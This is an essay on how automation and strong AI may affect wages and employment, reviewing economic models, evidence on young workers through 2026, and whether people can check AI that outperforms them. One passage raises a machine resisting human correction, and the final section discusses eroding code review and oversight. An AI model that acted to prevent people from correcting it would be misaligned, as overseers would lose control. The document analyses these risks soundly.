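The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain the effect of automation by treating the economy as a set of tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks, buyers spend the same amount on each, and people do 60 of them. Workers then receive 60 per cent of all income. If machines take over ten of those tasks, the workers' share falls to 50 per cent, which is known as the displacement effect.

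Workers can make up the loss in two ways. If automation makes the economy 20 per cent larger, half of the new total equals 60 per cent of the old one. Or, in the reinstatement effect, ten new tasks that people do better than machines might replace ten old ones that machines did, which brings the workers' share back to 60 per cent.

In a 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much automation had reduced demand for labour in the United States and how much new tasks had increased it. Between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced demand by about 0.5 per cent a year, and new tasks increased it by about as much. Over the next thirty years, automation reduced demand by about 0.7 per cent a year, while new tasks increased it by about 0.35 per cent. They inferred these figures from changes in workers' share of income in each industry, so the division between the two effects is approximate. But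 the figures suggest that new tasks do not automatically keep up with automation, and that they had fallen behind before the current wave of AI.

The best evidence for optimism comes from David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. They compared the US Census Bureau's lists of job titles over the decades and found that about 60 per cent of workers in 2018 had a kind of job that did not exist in 1940. This figure confirms how much the old forecasters could not see, though it somewhat overstates the change because some new titles are only specialised versions of old jobs. They also found that since 1980 most new work has appeared in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in poorly paid services, with much less in middle-paid jobs.

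People got these new jobs because no machine could learn them. Engineers had to study each task and build a machine for it, which often took decades, and people did the work in the meantime.

The share of tasks left to people depends on the length of that delay. Suppose 1 per cent of all tasks are new each year, replacing old ones, and people do each new task for 40 years before machines take it over. At any time people will be doing about 40 per cent of all tasks. If machines take over each new task after two years, that share falls to about 2 per cent, even though the economy invents new work just as quickly. Someone who points to the jobs created since 1940 therefore also has to explain why machines would be slow to learn the next ones.

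### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists think people will have useful work even if machines are better at everything. Mokyr and colleagues judged permanent mass unemployment unlikely, partly because of Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. They called it "nonsensical" to imagine that robots could have a comparative advantage in all activities. They are right by definition, but the law doesn't guarantee that people's work will pay enough to live on.

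Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 100 units of good A or 20 units of good B, and a person can make one unit of either. The AI gives up five units of A for every unit of B it makes, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in B, even though the AI makes it 20 times as fast.

If AI hours are scarce and A sells for $1, an AI can earn $100 an hour making A. It needs a twentieth of an hour to make a unit of B, so each B costs $5 in lost sales of A. A buyer would therefore pay a person up to $5 an hour to make B.

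Now suppose that anyone can rent more AI hours for $0.50 each. A twentieth of an hour costs $0.025, so nobody will pay a person more than that for a unit of B. The person's comparative advantage hasn't changed, but the most they can earn has fallen by a factor of 200.

The LessWrong essay makes the same point about horses. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer with one of each and three acres to plough gains by giving the horse one acre, because this frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse, the farmer is better off without it. Tractors even helped make horses cheaper to feed, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but this was not enough to keep horses in work.

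The worker who earns $0.025 an hour may be less poor than that sounds. With AI hours at $0.50, a unit of A costs half a cent to make. If its price falls that far, an hour's pay still buys five units of A, as it did when the pay was $5 and A cost $1. The worker is worse off if something they need does not become cheaper. A room that costs $10 a day takes two hours' work to pay for at $5 an hour, but 400 hours at $0.025.

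### An economy that would not miss us

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. He asks what would happen to wages if computers, with robots where necessary, could do every kind of work given enough computing power, and if the supply of that power grew without limit.

He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. All other work is supplementary, including crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics.

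Restrepo concludes that machines would eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, so comparative advantage would not reserve any of it for people. Suppose people made all the deliveries and machines did everything else. As computing power grew, factories would produce more goods, but the same number of people could deliver only so many. Deliveries would become so valuable that using some computing power for them would be profitable. People could still do bottleneck work too, but the cost of machines would set their pay.

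An hour of a person's work would then be worth *v* × *c*, where *c* is the amount of computing needed to replace it and *v* is what each unit of computing adds to output. In the example with goods A and B, *c* was a twentieth of an AI hour, and *v* was $100 when AI hours were scarce and $0.50 when they were not. Some supplementary work might still be done only by people, but they would earn less than *v* × *c* for it, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

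If all work is a bottleneck, total output is proportional to *Q* + *H*, where *Q* is the economy's computing power and *H* is the computing power needed to replace every worker. Workers' share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), so they receive half when *Q* equals *H* and 1 per cent when *Q* is 99 times *H*. Their wages do not fall, but nearly all of the growth goes to the owners of computers.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A typical group of workers could leave and form their own economy without AI, so their work in the AGI economy must be worth at least as much as what they would produce on their own. This applies to workers as a whole, so people with a particular skill could still lose heavily.

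The losses can be gradual or sudden, depending on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but nobody has worked out how to automate a worker's last few tasks, that worker may earn a large premium and lose it suddenly when somebody does.

The title of Restrepo's paper refers to a loss that wages don't measure. He writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in an AGI economy nobody would miss them.

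### Scarce computing and scarce land

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computing power will keep growing as he assumes. Microprocessors improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. The graphics chips that run most AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of visual tasks that computers can already do. It estimated that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automating the tasks halved every year.

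Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and that the world's computers could perform about 10<sup>21</sup> in early 2023, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match four billion workers, computing power would have to grow by a factor of between 40,000 and 4 million, which would take roughly 15 to 22 years if it doubled every year. On these figures, a shortage of computing power could protect wages for years. But the brain may be a poor guide to how much computing a task needs, since a pocket calculator does sums faster than any person with a tiny fraction of a brain's computing power.

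It might not protect them permanently. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that computing power may earn very high returns at first, perhaps for a long time, but could end up earning no more than other capital once there is enough of it. In the example, the price of an AI hour would then fall from $100 to $0.50.

Physical work might be a more lasting obstacle. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy that depends on physical tasks that take a great deal of computing power to automate. If computing power eventually stops growing, this requirement can be enough to keep people in those jobs. If it grows for ever, there will eventually be enough to automate any task that needs a finite amount, so the obstacle would last only if at least one essential task were impossible to automate. People already do all these tasks with ordinary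 muscles and brains, so it is hard to see why one should be impossible for every machine.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck will be the cost of people checking what AI produces. Without enough checking, the economy could fill with work that looks valuable but isn't. The need for checking would keep people employed only as long as they did it better than another machine.

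Scarcity of other resources could hurt workers instead of protecting them. Korinek and Suh show that a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals can hold back growth and eventually make wages collapse. The cause is the same as on Ricardo's farm, where horses and men needed the same food. Restrepo's argument about total wages also fails under such scarcity, because workers who set up their own economy without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy.

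Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy too. Even if it did not, he argues, wages and income from land combined would still be higher than before, and people own the land. But renters who own no land would not receive that income.

### Work that only people can do

Restrepo assumes that computers can do every kind of work, including care and companionship. Like Susskind, he doubts that people would insist on a human doctor if a machine were far better. He treats the lack of a human touch as a disadvantage that machines can overcome with enough computing power.

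Thompson and colleagues reply that this doesn't work for sport, where audiences want to watch people compete, as they do in chess. They also point out that as people become richer, they tend to want more health care, entertainment and education. Restrepo's model leaves out this change in demand.

Demand for services that people want only from other people could change his result. If people always spend 10 per cent of their income on such services, the workers who provide them will receive 10 per cent of all income, however large the economy becomes, and their pay will grow with it. This work could employ most people if they wanted enough of it, so it would be a mistake to call it a leftover.

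Horses show how this might look. *The demographics of the U.S. equine population* (Kilby, 2007) reports that the United States again had about ten million horses, many kept for riding, which a tractor can't replace. Other counts were closer to half that, and even the higher figure is well below the number of horses and mules in 1920.

People also have to be able to pay for one another's company. If most income goes to a few owners of computers, demand for human services will depend heavily on what those owners want. A thousand rich families might hire many servants, as Ricardo hoped landlords would, but those servants would be much more dependent on their employers than people who sell to millions of ordinary customers are on theirs.

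### Who owns the machines

In Restrepo's economy, who owned the computers would matter far more than what people earned from work. If workers' share of income is 1 per cent and everybody owns an equal part of the computers, the average worker receives 99 times as much from ownership as from work. Someone who owns no part of them has only their share of the 1 per cent. Restrepo suggests taxing the owners to pay everyone an income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns.

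Thompson and colleagues are less confident that workers would benefit, because Restrepo compares an economy after AGI with one that has no automation at all. Today's economy is already partly automated, and moving to full automation could leave workers worse off. They also fear that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power and stop workers from receiving even what their work is worth. Leontief's answer in 1979 was that people, unlike horses, can vote. That is a good answer as long as votes decide who gets the money, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last.

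### What the old failures can and cannot support

The old predictions of mass unemployment failed mainly because people could do the new work better than any machine, and because machines could not be made or run without people. Both are still largely true. In July 2026, for instance, AI agents still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. As long as both remain true, history gives good reason to expect people to find new work, though perhaps after a painful delay.

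Strong AI could do the new work too. Wages would then stay high only if computing power were scarce or demand for human company grew with the economy. In either case, pay would also have to keep up with the price of land and other things that machines cannot make cheap. Neither the machines the Luddites opposed nor the computers of the 1960s tested whether these conditions would hold, so the failure of past predictions about them is not evidence either way.

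Failed predictions about AI itself, such as Herbert Simon's in 1965, are a better reason for doubt. They suggest that strong AI may take longer than its builders expect, but not that wages would hold up once it arrived.

The record of failed predictions is even less useful against the fear of losing control. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, use a long history of alarms about technology and the mind as one of several objections to the claim that AI will erode shared knowledge. That history at least concerns a fear similar to the one they discuss. The failed forecasts of joblessness were about machines that could not resist people. A threshing machine could take a labourer's winter work, but it could not stop him from breaking it. Two centuries of such machines are no evidence of whether people could correct a machine that understood what they were doing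 and had a reason to prevent it.

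## What AI has done to employment so far

Older machines may be a poor guide to strong AI, but economists now have almost four years of data on AI itself, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have found no sign of AI causing mass unemployment in the United States, where most of the research comes from. People in their early twenties are finding it harder to get started in the kinds of work that AI does well, and economists disagree about why. The cause may be AI, interest rates, remote work or a decline in the job market for graduates that began long before ChatGPT.

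### Measuring exposure to AI

Few employers record which tasks they have given to AI, so most studies compare occupations by their exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up. One widely used set of scores comes from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. For each task in an occupation, they asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. A task counts fully if the model alone could do this, and half if it would need extra software. If six of an occupation's 20 tasks count fully and eight count half, its exposure is (6 + 4)/20, or 50 per cent.

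Like Frey and Osborne's risk scores, these are estimates of what machines could do in existing jobs. A high score does not mean that employers use AI for the work, or that AI would replace workers rather than help them. Other researchers measure how much people in each occupation use AI, which can produce a different ranking. According to a review for the think tank Brookings, workers in several highly exposed clerical occupations use AI little so far.

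### The gap among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which started much of the argument, uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million American workers. The study follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms, which employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares employment in November 2022 and June 2026.

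Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations, which is at most a mild slowdown. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, there would have been 110 young workers in them in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. There were 89, a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

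The 19 per cent figure compares young people's employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and does not measure the fall in their total employment. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer widens the gap by lowering employment in one group of jobs and raising it in the other. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9 per cent. Employment in every older age group grew over the same period, so young workers still fell behind.

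Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suspect that AI is better at replacing what people learn from books and courses than what they learn from years of practice. If so, recent graduates are more at risk than their experienced colleagues.

They also used data from Anthropic that sorts conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or gets help with it. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, growth was about ten percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation higher on that measure, and the difference shrank with age. Using AI for help with a task had no such link with falling employment. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is responsible, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce it. But the data cover only one company's users, and the conversations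 were sorted by Claude.

### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

Employers can reduce their junior staff without dismissing anyone, so the reduction does not appear in layoff counts. For example, if a firm with ten junior analysts loses three each year to departures or promotions and hires only two replacements each year, it will have seven after three years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that this is roughly what happened. After 2022, young workers in exposed occupations, like other workers, became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, but firms cut back more sharply on hiring them. Base pay changed little in comparison, though the payroll data leave out bonuses and pay in shares.

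Kaymak (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reached a similar conclusion in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* by following people in and out of unemployment. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing their jobs any faster.

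*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks claims for unemployment benefits. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe its results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among Californians with degrees whose jobs are exposed to AI. A study that counts only layoffs could therefore find some effect among these workers but miss most of the change in hiring.

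Most of the recent slowdown in the US job market probably has causes other than AI, even if workers in exposed occupations suffer most. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) breaks down the fall since July 2023 in the rate at which Americans leave unemployment. Workers in less exposed occupations accounted for about half of the fall. Those in highly exposed occupations accounted for at most about a third, because relatively few of the unemployed come from them.

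### Interest rates and other rival causes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. More expensive borrowing discourages firms from expanding, and technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall after rates began rising but before ChatGPT appeared.

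Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested the interest-rate explanation by comparing occupations that are similarly sensitive to interest rates. The estimated gap between the most and least exposed young workers fell only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the rate rises of 2022 affected office work. The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked and began to fall, which is stronger evidence against the explanation.

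The economist David Deming thinks remote work is a more likely cause of the decline in junior hiring than AI, since the decline began about six months before ChatGPT was released. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes him and describes a New York Fed analysis in which firms were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely. This makes sense if beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues. In the ADP data, allowing for remote work reduces the gap only from about 18 to 15 points, but researchers using online professional profiles found that remote work explains much more.

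Of the adjustments Brynjolfsson and colleagues make, the one for education reduces the gap most. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to about nine points. When they adjust for interest rates and remote work as well, it is eight points, and the uncertainty is large enough that the true gap could be zero.

Which figure is more accurate depends on why graduates are struggling. If AI replaces the knowledge people gain at college, comparing only jobs with similar shares of graduates removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is closer to the truth. If the market for graduates was getting worse anyway, the lower figure is better. The Cleveland Fed's *Young college graduates are losing one of their biggest advantages* (2025) supports the second explanation, because young graduates have been finding jobs ever more slowly since the 1990s. But education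 can't be the whole explanation, because even in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed.

The pandemic further complicates the timing. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when office workers could stay at home, and young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, so about 17 points need another explanation. SIEPR's review suggests that something other than AI probably started the decline in 2022, when models could do little, and that AI became a plausible cause by 2024. This combination fits the evidence better than AI or other causes alone.

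### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If AI were shutting young people out of work, unemployment should have jumped when the class of 2026 left college. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks for such a jump in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It covers people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer students.

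Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than during the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also checked whether unemployment had risen more for recent graduates than for older graduates and young people without degrees. If it rose by one point among recent graduates and by 0.8 among older ones, for example, only the extra 0.2 might be due to something that particularly affects beginners. They found no statistically significant rise in any of these comparisons.

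The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one recently. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate still showed no significant increase in 2026.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse but weaker evidence against a gradual decline. According to SIEPR, unemployment among new graduates had already reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. If AI had begun to reduce hiring by 2024, the summer of 2026 would look fairly normal compared with the previous two. Young people without degrees are also an imperfect comparison group, because many of them do work exposed to AI, such as customer service. The same problem affects the argument in *Class of 2026*, from the left-leaning think tank EPI, that AI is probably not to blame because unemployment has risen for young people with and without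 degrees.

Unemployment can also stay flat while young people lose access to good jobs, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop still counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, measured each college subject's exposure to AI by the occupations its recent graduates usually enter. It reports that employment soon after graduation fell by five percentage points among graduates of the most exposed subjects. Their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries.

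The Dallas Fed found that employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI fell mainly because fewer of them went straight from outside the workforce into a job, as students do when they have an offer before graduating. Someone who never starts looking for work doesn't count as unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's broader measure includes people who still want a job, but not those who return to college or stop wanting one.

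### Payroll records against surveys

ADP's records cover millions of people, so researchers can study 22-year-olds in a single occupation. Household surveys have far fewer people in each such group, so their estimates are noisier. But surveys are designed to represent the whole country, while the ADP sample contains too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants. Because it follows a fixed set of firms, it also leaves out new companies. If juniors moved to start-ups, the data would count the move as a job loss, though the results look similar when firms can enter and leave the sample.

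Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed by 13.2 points at the ADP firms but by only 2.2 points in the survey, a difference that could be chance.

Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In the survey, young people's employment in those fields grew 24.5 points more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, but in the ADP data it grew 7.4 points less. In professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 21.3 and 23.1 points. So the fall in office hiring looks real, but 19 per cent is probably too high for the country as a whole. Recent changes to the Census Bureau's survey weights make the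 exact difference hard to determine.

The Census Bureau's employer records aren't limited to ADP's clients, but they sort workers by industry instead of occupation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a study of these records by Lee Tucker, who found that hiring of young workers fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release. Some of the decline may have begun earlier.

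Studies of all workers together are the least likely to detect an effect, because workers aged 22 to 25, the group with the clearest losses, make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Yale Budget Lab's October 2026 analysis found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The analysis also found that the mix of occupations had not clearly shifted with AI's arrival. These findings can be true even if employers have become much less willing to hire beginners.

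According to SIEPR's review, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points for the least exposed, but Kaymak found a larger rise in exposed occupations. SIEPR used an exposure score from 2021, before ChatGPT, which may explain part of the difference.

### Evidence from Denmark and from firms that use AI

Another approach is to measure workers' use of AI directly instead of guessing it from their occupation's tasks. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in Denmark by linking workers' answers about chatbots to official records of jobs and pay. SIEPR reports their finding that AI had changed how people divided their tasks and time without affecting employment, hours or earnings. But the effects of early chatbots are not much of a guide to what happens when firms give whole projects to agents in 2026. SIEPR also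 cites a British study that found less hiring of young workers in exposed jobs, as in the American payroll data.

American firms that bought AI services grew their workforce by 10 per cent over the next two years, according to another study in SIEPR's review. But firms that were already growing may have been the most likely to buy AI, and they may have taken customers from rivals that shrank.

Company announcements are even less reliable. Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit to hiring too many people during the pandemic.

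### What each side can claim

People who think workers will still be needed can point to growing employment overall, including among experienced workers in exposed jobs, as well as the lack of a jump in graduate unemployment and the Danish results. Borovičková and Macaluso found a precedent in the early 2000s, when the spread of personal computers opened a similar but brief gap in job-finding between more and less exposed workers.

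Those who fear replacement can point to a gap that widened as AI improved, particularly in jobs where people hand whole tasks to it, and to the lower earnings of exposed graduates. They can also cite a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which counts 700,000 fewer white-collar jobs than in April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report puts the shortfall at 1.5 million against the pre-pandemic trend, though it also lists interest rates and earlier over-hiring as possible contributors.

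The next few years should help separate these explanations. If high interest rates and pandemic hiring caused the gap, it should narrow as their effects fade. If AI caused it, it should grow fastest where firms adopt AI most, and might spread to workers in their thirties as models learn more of what people learn from experience. The decline among exposed young workers is already sharpest in the states that use Claude most, which hints at AI as a cause, but those states may differ in other ways.

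### Why these figures cannot settle what strong AI would do

Many employers have barely started to use AI, so a small overall effect on hiring today could reflect a larger effect at the firms that use it. Suppose junior hiring has fallen by 2 per cent. Every firm might use AI and have cut junior hiring by 2 per cent, or a fifth of firms might use it and have cut junior hiring by 10 per cent. In the second case, the loss could grow fivefold as other firms adopt AI, even if the technology never improved. Estimates of adoption vary too much to tell these cases apart. SIEPR's review cites a Census Bureau figure of about 20 per cent of firms, while *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of surveyed firms in Texas used AI in May 2026, up from 40 per cent two years earlier.

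The rising demand for experienced workers is ambiguous in the same way. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker becomes more valuable as machines take over more of the job, until they take over the last task. Economists would therefore expect demand for senior staff to rise if experienced people will always be necessary, but also if AI is about to replace them. Data from a period when AI can do only some of the tasks can't show which is happening.

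The bad news for beginners doesn't prove that strong AI would end paid work either. Handloom weavers lost their trade while employment elsewhere grew. Exposure scores cover only existing jobs, so they omit any new work the reinstatement effect might create.

Fewer junior jobs could cause trouble long before strong AI arrives. EconoTimes reports that Claudia Sahm, an economist, wondered who would be ready to take over the top posts later if firms no longer had any beginners. An employer that gives a beginner's work to AI saves money but loses the chance to train someone who could later tell when the AI is wrong.

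## Whether people can direct and check machines that outdo them

Someone who can tell when an AI is wrong is valuable while the AI makes mistakes that people can see. What that person contributes is less clear once the machine is better at the job than they are. People may want "a human in the loop" to improve the results, to tell good work from bad, or to be able to stop the machine. A person may be useless for one of these purposes and essential for another.

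### Whether adding a person improves the results

For some years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, people and computers together played better chess than computers alone. In 2005 an online tournament let players use any help. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines, because they were skilled at deciding which program to trust in each position. The advantage of teams over computers alone faded as the programs improved.

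In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone looked for the same pattern in 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, each of which had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparisons between different tasks. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

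The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answer before deciding 69 per cent. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine.

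The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person checking it corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Together they are right in *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c* of cases, which is better than the AI alone only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, the person has to be more than about 2.7 times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a right answer. At 99 per cent, they have to be more than 99 times as likely.

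This counts every mistake as equally bad. If letting a harmful decision through does 100 times as much harm as blocking a good one, it is worth having a person check a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, as long as they block at least as large a share of the bad decisions as of the good ones. Giving people a veto over dangerous actions can therefore make sense long after they have stopped improving the average answer.

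Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with similar results. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination trailed the better of the people alone and the AI alone by 0.35. This shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so we can't conclude that teamwork is getting worse.

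Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the job. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this finding is exploratory and that something else about those experiments may explain it. It makes sense, though, because people who have their own part to do don't have to guess when to overrule a machine that is usually right.

A randomised trial in Sweden tested dividing breast screening between AI and radiologists. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the trial, called MASAI, which covered about 106,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read each lower-risk scan, and two read each of the others. Results published in 2025 showed that this method found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. A follow-up in 2026 found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often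 ones that readers had missed. The trial did not include AI working alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

People can also help by reaching their own conclusion before they see the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined the answers of doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI models alone, because the two made different mistakes. Written cases leave out much of a doctor's job, such as noticing what a patient hasn't mentioned. But the result suggests that a weaker adviser can be useful if their errors are independent of the AI's, which is less likely once they have read its answer.

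### Work that a computer can check

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so people can reject wrong answers to problems they could never have solved themselves. For example, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but only one multiplication to confirm that 83 and 97 do.

Mathematical proofs can have the same property if somebody writes them in Lean, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

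OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error, such as writing a plus for a minus, invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Such code would have exposed the error if it had covered that argument.

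According to Xena, the number of withdrawals was still only three in mid-November, which is encouraging. But that count includes only manuscripts in which somebody found a fatal error, and finding one takes a specialist. About 400 of the manuscripts have no Lean code. If each took a week to referee, one specialist would need about eight years to get through them.

Lean code doesn't remove the need for people either, because somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. In about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the Xena blog post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon. One manuscript is presented as a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is an intermediate result. OpenAI had not claimed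 otherwise, but anybody who saw that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed that a computer had checked the whole proof.

Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an online collection of mathematics translated into Lean, also warns that people must check whether the formal statements match the originals. Xena recommends several tests for Lean code written by AI, and notes that nobody has yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's batch. These tests take far less effort than refereeing a proof, so someone who understands the question can oversee a machine that is much better at mathematics than they are.

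### Work that somebody has to read

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Programmers can run tests on software, but the tests cover only the problems somebody thought of. Software companies therefore rely on code review, in which a colleague reads each proposed change, known as a pull request, before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The paper's cautious estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 and that company-wide trends explain the rest of the increase.

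The company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share that any colleague reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. On these figures, the number that no colleague reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while about half were still approved without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

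None of this showed up in the company's results, where developers reversed about the same share of changes as before. He and his colleagues call this a coarse measure of quality. The steady rate has two plausible explanations, and the study ended too soon to tell which is right. AI reviewers, which covered 84 per cent of pull requests by the end, may have caught the errors that other developers used to catch. Or the errors may take longer to surface, as when code works today but nobody understands it well enough to change it safely.

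The same thing seems to be happening among people who build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Colleagues reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that showed signs of AI, though this gap disappears when contributors are weighted differently. Among "fleet operators", whose work showed more signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but it had been only about 50 per cent before AI agents came into use.

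Using one AI to check another adds little if both miss the same things, as with the radiologist and the software that reads lung scans. *AutoAnalysis* itself relied partly on this kind of check. AI agents did most of the research for it, screening 15,495 records and extracting the figures from the papers they selected. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage by hand and had an agent from a different family of models check more. They admit that models from different families may still make similar errors, and that agreement between two agents does not prove either right.

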